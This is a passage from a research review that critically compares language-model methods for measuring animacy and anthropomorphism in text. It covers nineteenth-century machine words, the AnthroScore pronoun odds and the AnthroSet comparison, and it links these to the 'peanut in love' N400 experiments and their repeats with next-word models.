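With the same words around the gap, the predicted fillers change from mostly living things to mostly lifeless ones. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues note that the later models predict machine words more often, but the shift from workers to machines isn't gradual. If the listed scores are the inputs to softmax, the odds of "men" to "machine" were about 24 to 1 for 1850–1875 and 42 to 1 for 1875–1890, then fell to slightly below even for 1890–1900. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues also say that they cherry-picked the example.

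The sentence is ambiguous, since "stopped working" can mean that people stopped labouring or that a device broke down. A shift from "men" to "machine" suggests that the second sense had become more likely in such a context, not that anyone thought of machines as more or less alive.

Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English*, describe how the project made these models. They continued training ordinary BERT on books from before 1850, then trained the resulting model on books from 1850–1875, and so on. Even the earliest model had therefore learned from Wikipedia first, and the latest had been trained on books from all four periods. A difference between two models may come from the period, the amount of extra training or the mix of books. Hosseini and colleagues say the criteria for including books in the collection are unclear. The fillers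 for the 1890s include "mercury", "lead" and "mine", perhaps only because the collection has many books on mining from that decade.

Another example comes closer to atypical animacy. A writer describes a room where the only sound was the "hymn to Labour" of the sewing machines by the wall. With "machines" masked, the pre-1850 model predicts "girls", "women", "men", "boys" and "children", while present-day BERT predicts "machines", "tables" and "stalls". The old model would mark the sentence as animate, which seems right because the machines are described as singing. But the singing may not be the reason for its predictions. Sewing machines came into wide use only after 1850, so a model trained on earlier books would predict people in "Our sewing ____" even if the sentence didn't mention singing.

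The period-matched models had an F-score of 0.766, practically the same as present-day BERT's 0.768, though they should have done best if the point of tuning is to match the writer's own time. The pre-1850 model scored 0.786 on sentences from the whole century, perhaps because it predicts words for people where later models predict words for machines. None of these differences is statistically significant. The figures for period-matched models don't support the claim by Hosseini and colleagues, who cite the animacy study as evidence that tuned models generally help when they match the date of the text.

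### Whose expectations the fillers express

A model's prediction for a masked word reflects what many writers put in similar sentences. When the pre-1850 model predicts "girls" beside "sewing", a historian can learn something about the books it was trained on. The passage in which a writer heard a hymn in the machines is interesting because that writer thought of something different. The method finds such passages by comparing the writer's word with what other writers usually put, so it depends on training the model on the right writers.

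Tuning a present-day model on old books only partly adapts it to older English. *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?* (Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, 2024) tested three models on 60 masked sentences from different kinds of English. The models were ordinary BERT, a BERT trained only on texts from 1500 to 1950, and a present-day BERT tuned on British Library books (not the Living Machines version). In "Have you come ____ to torment us before the time?", the model trained on old texts gave "hither" a probability of 0.74. The tuned model's top prediction was "here", at 0.56, the same word ordinary BERT ranked first. For a sentence asking whether men who are known sexual ____ should be given a platform, ordinary BERT predicted "orientation" and "misconduct", whereas the model trained on old texts predicted a word ending, then "offenders" and "drunkards".

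Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tuned GPT-4o-mini on passages from 1905–1914. An automatic dating program could hardly distinguish its output from real passages of the period. But when expert readers saw a real passage next to three model answers, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately on whether an answer was plausible for 1914 (a kappa of 0.55, on a scale similar to alpha), so the annotators of the machine sentences can't simply stand in for Victorian readers either. The annotators and Victorian readers may even have different objects in mind, since nineteenth-century newspapers used "machine" for prams and weighing scales, according to Living with Machines' *What was a machine?*

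Researchers can now train fairly large models on old text alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a historical collection of 54 billion tokens, more than ten times the size of the British Library set. Talkie-1930, a next-word model with 13 billion parameters, was trained only on text published before 1931. Its counterpart, trained on the present-day web, has the same architecture and training budget according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so the two differ mainly in their training data.

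*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the twins on passages from 1831 to 1930 with a missing phrase or sentence. Each model had to give the original wording a higher probability than several alternatives, some of them anachronistic in style. Talkie-1930 succeeded on 39.5% of these items and its web-trained twin on 18.2%. Tuning on period text raised a small present-day model, Qwen 2.5, from 8.6% to 36.2%. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2020 F-scores that training text matters, and they also show how much tuning can achieve. Style accounts for some of the difference between the twins, because modern phrasing can affect a long answer's probability at many points. This matters less when only a single noun is missing.

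The best commercial models do far better when they write their own answers. GPT-6 Astra, told the date and type of source, scored 93% on the same kind of item. But an animacy score requires realistic probabilities for many possible answers, and assigning those is a different ability from producing one suitable answer. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested yet gives a firm basis for studying how the probability of a statement varied with time, nationality or genre.

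Even a model trained on no modern text doesn't represent one point of view. For Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie-1930 a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When asked about its profession, age and home, it mostly answered as the kind of person who got into print: a man, often a Londoner, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or gentleman.

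*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) distinguishes claims about texts, discourse and populations. It argues that historical models capture the structure of surviving archives, not past minds. "This sentence has a machine where books of the time usually had a person" is a claim about a text, and masking can support it if the training books are suitable. "Writers increasingly described machines as workers" is a claim about discourse, and supporting it requires many sentences and a known selection of books. "Victorians thought of machines as alive" is a claim about a population, most of whom left no books.

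### Humans, animals and machines in science fiction

Using a single model on different texts is one way to avoid differences between models. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert did this in *Estranged Predictions* (2025) to test whether science fiction blurs the boundaries between humans, animals and machines. They took 336 works from a series of science fiction classics and a random sample of 700 works of general fiction, mostly from 1910 to 2000. They masked "human", "human being", "animal" and "machine" and their plurals, one at a time, in about 20,700 sentences and collected RoBERTa's top five predictions for each masked term.

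Google's Gemini then sorted each filler into a category, given the sentence it came from. It could use the three main categories, others such as "fictional being", or new ones it created. Gemini can recognise that "hands" are workers without a dictionary lookup, and unlike WordNet it can separate people from animals. But its judgements add a second model's interpretation to the first's, and Liu and colleagues report only that it sorted more than 98% of the fillers, not how many it sorted correctly.

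They used three measures. Retention is the share of fillers in the same category as the masked word, and replacement is the share in a particular other category. Both count all five fillers equally, so one with a probability of 0.02 matters as much as one with 0.35. (Weighting by probability gave similar patterns.) Entropy measures how evenly the probability p is spread over the five fillers:

H = − sum of p(w) × log p(w)

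| Masked word | Category of fillers | Science fiction | General fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine (retention) | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| Machine | Human | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Machine | Animal | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Animal | Animal (retention) | 30.8% | 36.5% |
| Animal | Human | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| Animal | Machine | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Human | Human (retention) | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Human | Animal | 6.5% | 6.0% |
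| Human | Machine | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The results for machines fit the hypothesis. In science fiction, RoBERTa was less likely to predict a machine where the author had written "machine", and about 39% more likely to predict a person. The results for animals were more complicated. RoBERTa was less likely to predict an animal where the author had written one, but it was also less likely to predict a person, so its predictions must have moved to other categories. For example, where Frank Herbert wrote in *Dune* that humans must never submit to "animals", RoBERTa's top prediction was "God".

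Entropy rose significantly only for machines, from 1.74 to 1.85. If these figures are in bits, the rise is equivalent to going from 3.3 to 3.6 equally likely fillers out of five. The difference in pattern between the two collections accounts for only 0.15% of the variation in entropy, so it is little help in judging any one sentence. The true uncertainty is also larger than reported, because the significance tests treat every sentence as independent, though a single novel about robots can supply many of them.

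RoBERTa may also predict human words in place of a machine that the writer has not humanised. In Joseph O'Neill's *Land Under England*, a narrator says that people might as well have tried to marry a woman "to one of their ____". RoBERTa predicts "sons", as most readers would. O'Neill wrote "machines", and the remark makes sense only if a machine is nothing like a son. The measure counts this as a machine replaced by a human, although O'Neill was relying on the difference between them. Liu and colleagues read the example as RoBERTa restoring a human-centred view that the novel had disturbed. That is a fair description of the prediction, but it is not evidence of how the novel portrays machines.

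Some replacements in the other direction come from grammar. The search for "human" also finds the adjective, as in the "human machine" of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* With "human" masked, RoBERTa predicts "sewing" and "washing", because those are common kinds of machine. The phrase does compare people to machines, but the fillers would be the same in a passage about ordinary household machines.

The words for people that the model predicts in place of "machine" also differ by genre. In science fiction the most common are general words such as "man", "people" and "woman", whereas general fiction has more "soldier", "driver" and "pilot". Liu and colleagues conclude that science fiction portrays machines as having an inner life, and general fiction as extensions of human work. A more mundane explanation is that "machine" in a twentieth-century novel often means a car or an aeroplane, and that drivers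 and pilots appear in the same sentences. Human readers could help decide between these explanations by judging a sample of the sentences with the original word visible, as the annotators of the nineteenth-century sentences did.

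## Measuring whether a text treats AI as human by pronoun odds

Coll Ardanuy and colleagues' method for nineteenth-century writing about machines accepts any word the model predicts for the masked slot, then checks whether that word names a living thing. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to present-day writing about AI, but compares only pronouns. English speakers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a device "it". If a model predicts "she" where a writer put "the system", the rest of the sentence presumably describes the system in terms that mostly apply to people. Cheng and colleagues worry that this anthropomorphism gives the public an exaggerated idea of what AI can do.

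### From pronouns to a score

The software finds each mention of the AI system in a text and masks the phrase that contains it. RoBERTa then gives a probability for every token at the gap, and the score of the sentence is

A = log( P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) )

The human pronouns are "he", "she", "her" and "him", and the non-human ones are "it" and "its", with most of their capitalised forms. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 0 means both groups are equally probable, and a score of 1 means human pronouns are 2.7 times as probable. A text's score is the average over its masked sentences.

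Cheng's slides, *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, give two examples. A sentence beginning "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" scores 1.9, which means that when "Large language models" is masked, human pronouns are e^1.9, or about 6.7, times as probable as non-human ones. The second example, "Our approach delivers forecast improvements over a competitive benchmark", scores −5.5, so non-human pronouns are about 245 times as probable as human ones. A text made up of just these two sentences would average −1.8, so a text's score can be negative even when one of its sentences scores as strongly human.

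The score ignores every word except the pronouns on the two lists. Probabilities of 67% and 10% give the same score, 1.9, as 0.067% and 0.01%. The probabilities in the first example are probably closer to the lower pair, because the next word after the gap is "don't", which calls for "they" or a plural noun. Cheng and colleagues leave out "they" because writers use it for both people and things. They report that the score still works for plurals, but here it compares two pronouns that are both ungrammatical. "He don't" is also familiar from dialogue and song lyrics, perhaps more so than "it don't", which could raise the score for reasons unrelated to thinking. Scoring the sentence in the singular ("A large language model doesn't actually think") would avoid this problem.

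### Whether a high score for a denial is an error

The first example gets a high score for treating language models as human, although it denies that they think. Cheng and colleagues define anthropomorphism as attributing human-like feelings, mental states and behaviour to something that isn't human. By this definition, "don't actually think" is the opposite of anthropomorphism and doesn't justify a high score. But the same sentence also says that models make things up, which is a human way to describe a program that outputs false statements, so a high score for the sentence as a whole is defensible.

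Cheng and colleagues also describe AnthroScore as a measure of how much a text may lead its readers to anthropomorphise something. A sentence denying that language models think could conceivably do that. People don't usually deny that ordinary objects think, so denying it of language models suggests that the question is worth raising. But a reader who already believed that language models think would presumably believe it less after reading the sentence.

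We can't tell from the score which of these applies. RoBERTa predicts what usually fills the gap, and the subject of "think" is usually a person, with or without "don't" (masked models are often insensitive to negation anyway). A simple check would be to delete "don't actually" and score the sentence again. If the result is still about 1.9, the score reflects that the sentence is about thinking, regardless of what it claims about thinking. That would matter little in a study of which topics come up in writing about AI, but a count of claims that AI can think would also include denials of those claims.

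A researcher who uses a current language model as a judge can tell it how to treat denials. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mark anthropomorphic phrases in short descriptions of chatbot conversations and told it not to flag negated claims such as "AI does not understand language". In a manual check of 100 descriptions, 94% of its marks were correct, and it found 92% of the phrases that people had marked.

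In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, in either an anthropomorphic or a plainer version. The version made little difference to how readers' opinions changed on questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, or whether people could lose control of it. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and some of their opinions did change. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether the systems seemed human, and a single session is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. But the result means that a researcher can't infer an effect on opinion from a high AnthroScore alone.

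### Evidence that the score tracks anthropomorphism

Cheng and colleagues tested the score against human judgements of 400 masked sentences, 300 chosen at random and 100 chosen to include more extreme scores. Two of the authors, who could not see the scores, marked whether each sentence implied that the masked thing could feel, act on its surroundings, or think. On the random sentences, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.40 at first, but rose to 0.87 after they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the sentences.

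They then split each set at its own average score and used a chi-square test to check whether sentences above the average were more often anthropomorphic. Those sentences were, with chi-square values of 17.98 for the random set and 11.26 for the other, both far beyond what chance would normally produce. However, chi-square values grow with the number of sentences. Dividing each value by the number of sentences and taking the square root gives the strength of the relation on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.24 for the random set and 0.34 for the other. The score is clearly related to the authors' judgements but a poor guide to any one sentence.

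The averages were also very different, at −3.28 in the random set and 1.32 in the other, so a score of 0 counts as high in the random set and low in the other. At −3.28, "it" and "its" are about 27 times as probable as the human pronouns, so a "high" score in the random set means only that a sentence scores as more human than is usual in research abstracts.

As a second check, Cheng and colleagues used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion or work, to compare sentences that scored above 1 with those that scored below −1. As they expected, words for emotion, perception and the body were more common in the high-scoring group. But words in the "cognition" category were more common in the low-scoring group, although thinking is one of the three parts of their definition. They suggest this is because the category includes words like "but", "not" and "if", along with the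 cause-and-effect language common in science.

That may be the main reason, but a narrower test did not go much better. Of 14 verbs such as "think", "believe" and "understand", only "understand" was significantly more common in high-scoring sentences, while "assume", "know" and "mean" were more common in low-scoring ones. In an abstract, the researchers are often the ones who assume or know something, so counting verbs without checking their subjects is a weak test of how a sentence portrays the model. This weakness also applies to the results that agreed with the score. With about a million sentences, even small differences in word use are statistically significant.

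Cheng and colleagues scored about 602,000 abstracts from computer science and statistics and 55,000 from computational linguistics. Average scores rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others. The headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited papers from the computer science and statistics collection scored higher than the abstracts did.

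### What pronouns leave out

Pronouns are a convenient sign of humanness because they are short, common and easy to interpret. Using them also avoids the dictionary lookup of the Living Machines method. But a pronoun has to fit the grammar of the sentence and agree with other pronouns nearby.

Cheng and colleagues' examples illustrate both problems. One sentence with a score below −1 describes DeepMind as a pioneer in making AI models that can mimic human cognition. The masked phrase comes before "that have the capability", where neither "she" nor "it" fits well, so the low score is weak evidence of how the sentence portrays the models. In another example, a passage by Darwin, a tortoise arrives at a spring and "he buries his head in the water". With the tortoise masked, the remaining "he" and "his" make "he" the obvious filler. Here the method detects a pronoun that Darwin wrote, which a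 simple search would also find.

In writing about AI, the remaining pronoun is usually "it" or "its". If "The model" is masked in the invented sentence "The model decides which of its answers to trust", "its" makes "it" the most likely filler, even though deciding and trusting are things people do. Writers can call something "it" throughout a text and still credit it with beliefs and intentions.

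"It" also has uses that "he" and "she" lack. When "The network turns out to be hard to train" becomes "____ turns out to be hard to train", "it" could refer to the network or be the empty "it" of "it turns out to be hard to train a network". Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, points out that such uses raise the probability of "it" whatever the sentence is about. Miller adapted AnthroScore to AI-written text to test whether seven style rules made the output of Claude Sonnet 4 less human. The average score fell from −0.96 to −1.94. But sentences without a first-person pronoun had no word to mask, so Miller put "The" and a mask in front of them, which tends to lower the score. Miller did this to 99% of the sentences written under the rules and 77% of the others, so some of the fall comes from the procedure. Miller therefore treats the result as supporting evidence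 for a separate count of anthropomorphic words and phrases, which fell from 1,233 to 33.

### Testing both methods on the same sentences

In *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) compared the only two open-source tools then available for this task, AnthroScore and the Living Machines method. Their dataset has 600 sentences from research abstracts. To find them, they searched for AI terms used with words such as "decide", "conscious" or "tutor". The searches covered six constructions, including AI as the subject of a human verb ("the system decides") and as its object ("the users tricked the system"). Annotators labelled about half of the sentences as anthropomorphic, 29% as not anthropomorphic and 22% as inconclusive.

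Comparisons with people were always labelled inconclusive because, Lonke and colleagues reason, likening a model to a human may humanise it but may also draw attention to the difference. The annotators of nineteenth-century sentences disagreed in the same way about "mere machines".

AnthroScore masks the whole noun phrase. Lonke and colleagues also tested a version that masks only the name of the AI system and leaves its description visible. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F-scores for the anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic classes, excluding the inconclusive sentences. The middle column is recalculated from their separate figures for each class.

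| Construction and mask | AnthroScore, as reported | AnthroScore, recalculated | Living Machines method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb subjects, whole phrase | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Verb objects, whole phrase | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Adjectives, whole phrase | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Verb subjects, name only | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Verb objects, name only | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Adjectives, name only | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

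The reported average F-scores for AnthroScore seem to contain an error. For verb subjects with the whole phrase masked, its F-scores were 0.254 for anthropomorphic sentences and 0.699 for the others. Their average is 0.48, but the reported figure is 0.32, which is their sum divided by three. The same is true of all six AnthroScore averages, whereas those for the other method are divided by two. The software probably counted "inconclusive", an answer only AnthroScore could give, as a third class with an F-score of zero. Labelling every verb-subject sentence as non-anthropomorphic would score about 0.34, which is above AnthroScore's reported average but below its corrected one. Even the corrected average is far below the other method's.

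AnthroScore rarely labeled a sentence anthropomorphic, but with its own masking it produced no false positives. It found 14.5% of the anthropomorphic verb subjects, 12.5% of the verb objects and 11.4% of the adjectives. The Living Machines method found 62%, 80% and 43%, with some false positives.

### When the mask hides the evidence

In the phrase "conscious AI systems", the only anthropomorphic word is "conscious". AnthroScore masks the whole phrase, so "We discuss the risks of conscious AI systems" becomes "We discuss the risks of ____". The score would be the same if the writer had put "reliable AI systems". As in the strong wine example, the mask hides the word under study, but here it also hides the context that was supposed to show how the writer saw the AI systems.

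Masking only the name leaves "conscious ____", where no pronoun fits, since people don't write "conscious she" or "conscious it". The Living Machines method can fill the gap with a noun, and masking only the name raised the share of anthropomorphic adjectives it found from 43% to 48%. The gain may be small because the noun after such an adjective is often not a living thing anyway. "Malicious", for example, commonly describes software. Both methods did better when the adjective followed the verb, as in "the model is smart", because AnthroScore's mask then leaves the adjective visible and a pronoun fits the gap.

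Possessives and role nouns show the effect of the mask more clearly. Lonke and colleagues labelled all of these sentences as anthropomorphic, so the table gives only the share each method found.

| Construction | Mask | AnthroScore | Living Machines method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessives ("ChatGPT's cognitive abilities") | Whole phrase | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| Possessives | Name only | 11.7% | 78.3% |
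| Role nouns ("the AI coach") | Whole phrase | 10.6% | 47.0% |
| Role nouns | Name only | 8.6% | 20.0% |

For possessives, masking the whole phrase removes "cognitive abilities", while masking only the name leaves "____'s cognitive abilities". A noun such as "person" fits there, which explains the jump to 78.3%, but pronouns don't because they have their own possessive forms. "It's" is a common misspelling of "its", which may inflate the probability of "it". Masking the "'s" as well would let "its" fit, but the published list of human pronouns has no "his" to compare it with.

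With role nouns, the narrower mask gave worse results. "Dialogues with ____" allows many words for people, even though "coach" is hidden. "Dialogues with the ____ coach" keeps the most human word in the phrase, but the likely words for the gap are now ones like "football" or "new", which the dictionary lookup will not classify as living. A person reading "the AI coach" sees the human role at once, but the method misses it because it classifies only the words predicted for the gap and ignores "coach". Lonke and colleagues conclude that masking suits verbs best, since the verb always stays visible and restricts what its subject or object can be.

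This second test had no negative examples, so a method that called every sentence anthropomorphic would have scored 100%. The 78.3% score shows that the narrower mask helps with possessives, but it doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly label phrases like "ChatGPT's training data" as anthropomorphic.

### How fair the comparison is

Lonke and colleagues counted a sentence as anthropomorphic for AnthroScore only if it scored above 1, and as non-anthropomorphic only if it scored below −1. They counted any score in between as a miss. The limits come from Cheng and colleagues, who used them to pick out clear examples. But when Cheng and colleagues tested the score against human judgement, they split the sentences at the average, which was −3.28 in the random sample. A score of −2 was therefore high in their test but would be low in AnthroSet.

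The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many sentences this affects. These are the counts for verb subjects with the whole phrase masked.

| AnthroScore | Labelled anthropomorphic | Labelled not anthropomorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Below −1 | 36 | 50 |

If every score above −1 counted as anthropomorphic, AnthroScore would find 19 of the 55 anthropomorphic sentences instead of 8, with 7 false alarms. Macro F1 would rise from 0.48 to 0.58, still well below the Living Machines method's 0.75. An even lower threshold might help further, but the results don't break down the scores of the 86 sentences below −1. A ranking measure, like the one Coll Ardanuy and colleagues used, would have compared the two methods without depending on a threshold.

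*AI as We Describe It* (2025) applies AnthroScore to public discussion of language models in health and treats a score above 0 as a sign that a sentence is more likely to frame the model as human. However, at least 36 of the 55 anthropomorphic sentences in AnthroSet would score below 0. Comparisons between groups of texts are safer if the groups use similar grammar, because they don't depend on a correct zero point. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) makes such comparisons and finds high rates of anthropomorphism in research on ethics. Headlines and abstracts, however, are written very differently, so part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found between them could come from how well pronouns fit each style.

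The Living Machines method had another advantage in Lonke and colleagues' test: it received the sentences before and after the one with the mask, while AnthroScore received only the sentence with the mask. Neighbouring sentences had helped the method only modestly on the nineteenth-century texts, so they probably explain some of the gap, but not most.

The labels are also uncertain, as they were at first for Cheng and colleagues and for the nineteenth-century machines. One annotator labelled every sentence, and two others each labelled part of a 20% sample of the verb and adjective sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.39 for one part and 0.22 for the other. It rose to 0.92 and 0.60 when Lonke and colleagues left out every sentence that either annotator had found inconclusive. The annotators therefore mostly agreed when both chose a side, but they often disagreed about whether a sentence was clear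 enough to choose one. The main results leave out the inconclusive sentences, so they depend on one person's view of which sentences were clear. They are also weak evidence of performance on ordinary text, where a detector can't skip the hard cases.

### The effect of AI vocabulary

Lonke and colleagues raise another objection that applies to masked prediction in general. AI researchers have given technical meanings to many words for human activities, such as "learning", "attention", "memory" and "hallucination". A masked model trained on enough of this writing will predict "the network" before "learns" or "ChatGPT" before "hallucinates". Its fillers will then be names of AI systems, and the same sentence will count as less anthropomorphic. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because RoBERTa's training data already contained anthropomorphic metaphors.

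AnthroScore's restriction to pronouns probably only reduces the problem, though Lonke and colleagues think the restriction avoids it. Writers who say a network learns also call the network "it", so a model trained on their texts should give "it" a higher probability before "learns" too.

The same mechanism can work in the opposite direction when the model is older than the text. RoBERTa dates from 2019, before researchers and journalists wrote much about chatbots that hallucinate. A model trained on few examples of the technical sense is likely to fill the blank in "____ hallucinates" with a word for a person. Some of the rise in scores up to 2023 may therefore reflect new technical terms that RoBERTa was not trained on, rather than a growing tendency to see AI as human. This mechanism might also help explain why the Living Machines method did so well. Lonke and colleagues describe its version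 of BERT as tuned on nineteenth-century texts, and such a model is even less likely to predict a computer program as the subject of "understands".

They did not test any of this directly. One test would be to score the same sentences with a model trained on text from before 2022 and another trained on later text, much as *Living Machines* compared models from different decades. If the newer model gave lower scores mainly to sentences with words like "hallucinate" and "attention", that would support the explanation.

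Another question is whether technical terms should count as anthropomorphic at all. When Cheng and colleagues labelled their sentences, they decided that saying a model "learns" patterns from data was not anthropomorphic, since that is what such models are designed to do. But "learn" was one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, so the score and the labels follow different rules for one of the most common verbs in the field. Lonke and colleagues told their annotators to consider whether a word had a technical meaning and then whether the context presented the AI as a thinker or as a tool. A method that masks the mention of the AI system can't apply such a rule, because "learns" is a technical term only if the learner is a machine.

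### Training a model on human labels

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on labelled examples instead of masking words. Three students labelled 4,340 claims about AI from conference abstracts and news articles, and an academic reviewed their decisions. They found that 77.0% of the claims were not anthropomorphic. Another 19.3% were ambiguous, such as "the model learnt", which a specialist would read as a technical term but a lay reader might take literally. The remaining 3.7% were explicitly anthropomorphic, such as "the model understands". Anthropomorphic sentences are therefore much rarer in ordinary text than in AnthroSet, so false alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary text.

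Shardlow and colleagues gave each claim 0, 0.5 or 1 point and averaged the points for each abstract. They then trained four models on 484 abstracts to predict this average and tested them on 119 others. The best, XLNet, had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores. RoBERTa reached 0.47 and BERT 0.43, compared with 0.19 for AnthroScore.

The comparison with AnthroScore is again uneven. The trained models had learned from abstracts from the same conference as the test abstracts, labelled by the same annotators. AnthroScore had no such training, and Shardlow and colleagues ran it with a list of terms for language models that leaves out "model", "system" and "approach", so it would miss many of the descriptions that people labelled. They also report that AnthroScore's predictions fit the labels far worse than guessing the average would, but this is mostly because the way they converted its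 scores to a scale from 0 to 1 made them much too high. The correlation is a fairer measure because a simple change of scale doesn't affect it.

Even so, RoBERTa itself did much better when trained on labels than when used to predict pronouns. The text must therefore contain some of the information about anthropomorphism that pronoun odds miss, including the name of the AI system, which indicates whether "learns" is a technical term.

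XLNet is far from reliable on individual abstracts, since its predictions account for only 23% of the variation in the labels. Shardlow and colleagues also had four team members judge 100 new abstracts, 25 from each quarter of the predicted range. They found some anthropomorphism in 13% of their judgements for the lowest quarter, 30% and 43% for the middle two, and 51% for the highest. The share rose with the predictions, but even in the highest quarter the judges found no anthropomorphism about half the time.

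Asking a language model for the score directly worked worst. Shardlow and colleagues tried three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of their predictions had a correlation above 0.06 with the labels. GPT-5.4 did much better for Hou and colleagues a year later, so this result is out of date as evidence of how well the approach can work. Hou and colleagues' task was easier in one respect, because the model had to find phrases that matched detailed written instructions, while Shardlow and colleagues' models had to estimate an average over a whole abstract. Running GPT-5.4 on AnthroSet, with the AI system visible and the annotators' own guidelines as instructions, would give a more direct comparison with masking.

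## A peanut in love and the next word

AnthroScore and the Living Machines method both hide the name of the thing they classify, so they can't show how a model interprets that name when the text treats the thing as alive. Other studies leave the name visible and look at the words that follow it. After a story about a peanut that sings about a girl, a model that treats the peanut as alive should give "in love" a higher probability than "salted" in "The peanut was ____". Psychologists had already measured how people respond to such stories, so models can be compared directly with people.

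### How listeners respond to a living object

The human measure is the N400, the brain response mentioned earlier with Ettinger's test sentences. Every content word produces this negative voltage at the scalp, and it is larger when the word is harder to relate to its context. Listeners don't have to judge anything, so researchers can record it while people follow a story.

In *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) used the N400 to test theories that listeners first combine the meanings of the words in a sentence and only then consider the wider story. If these theories are right, "The girl comforted the clock" should always cause difficulty at "clock", even in a story about a depressed clock.

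Nieuwland and Van Berkum's first experiment used 60 spoken Dutch stories, each in two versions. In one story, a psychotherapist sees a patient with emotional problems, who is either a sailor or a yacht. Among the 24 listeners whose recordings they analysed, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence, but not significantly so in the third or fifth. In the third sentence, however, the verb just before the noun, "consoled", still produced a larger N400 in the yacht version. The researchers suggest that listeners already expected the yacht to come next but didn't yet fully accept it as someone to console. This difference was gone by the fifth sentence.

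Repetition might explain part of the result, since repeated words become easier to process. The second experiment therefore measured the response to a new word. Forty-two people heard 60 stories about objects portrayed as alive, including a dancing peanut with a big smile who sings about a girl he has just met. Near the end, the story describes the peanut as either in love or salted. "Salted" produced the larger N400, although it is the more usual description of a peanut.

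A smaller N400 shows that a word was easier to process, not that the listener thought of the peanut as alive. The listeners' later reports are better evidence of that. Almost all said they had imagined cartoon-like characters that walked, talked and had feelings. One instead understood the stories through reference transfer, in which the name of a thing stands for something connected with it, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich".

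In *Adaptation to Animacy Violations during Listening Comprehension* (2019), Boudewyn, Blalock and colleagues played four-sentence English stories to 24 people. The main character was either a person, such as an uncle, or an object, such as a pepper. In the first sentence, predicates that normally need a living subject produced a more positive voltage when the subject was inanimate. This effect began in the time window of the N400, but a larger N400 would have made the voltage more negative. Boudewyn and colleagues interpret the effect as a P600, a later positive response that often accompanies conflict between grammar and meaning. The effect had disappeared by the second sentence.

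In the fourth sentence, "spicy" produced a larger N400 than "panicked" for the pepper, which agrees with the peanut result. But "spicy" was still easier to process for the pepper than for the uncle, so listeners were still using their knowledge of ordinary peppers. Names of objects also produced a larger N400 than names of people when they opened the second or fourth sentence, and the difference did not shrink as the story went on. Boudewyn and colleagues attribute it to a preference in English for living subjects, which a short story was not enough to override. Whether people appear to have fully adapted to a living pepper therefore depends on which word one measures.

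### The same stories for next-word models

In *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle repeated these experiments with ten next-word models. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, three of OPT and three of LLaMA, ranging from 117 million to 30 billion parameters. They translated the Dutch stories into English and measured surprisal instead of the N400, because earlier work had found that the two are correlated.

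| Experiment | Stories | Comparison | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 60 | "Oar" and "sailor" at the first, third and fifth measured mentions | Gap no longer significant at the third point in the largest models only |
| Context | 60 | "Foolish" and "valuable" for a living diamond | "Foolish" less surprising in all ten |
| Adaptation | 120 | Words that imply life, applied to a peanut or a fellow, in the first two sentences | Gap smaller in larger models but still significant in all ten |

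In the repetition experiment, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. The object's name started with much higher surprisal than the person's, and both then fell steeply. By the fifth point, the large models were more likely to show no significant gap. Hanna and colleagues also gave the original Dutch stories to Dutch versions of GPT-2, where the gap was still significant at the fifth point in every model.

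The context experiment has the clearest result. In over 90% of stories like the one about a diamond who eats erasers and wants to sing, the large models gave the adjective for a living thing a higher probability than the ordinary one. Without the story, the models' average surprisal was lower for the ordinary adjective.

The adaptation experiment used stories from Boudewyn and colleagues' study, such as one about a lucky peanut who has a big smile and is then amazed at his good fortune. From the first sentence to the second, surprisal fell only slightly for the objects and stayed level or rose for the people, so the gap between them narrowed. Hanna and colleagues compare this with a sharp drop in the N400 in the original study, but the effect that disappeared there was a positive shift, not a larger N400.

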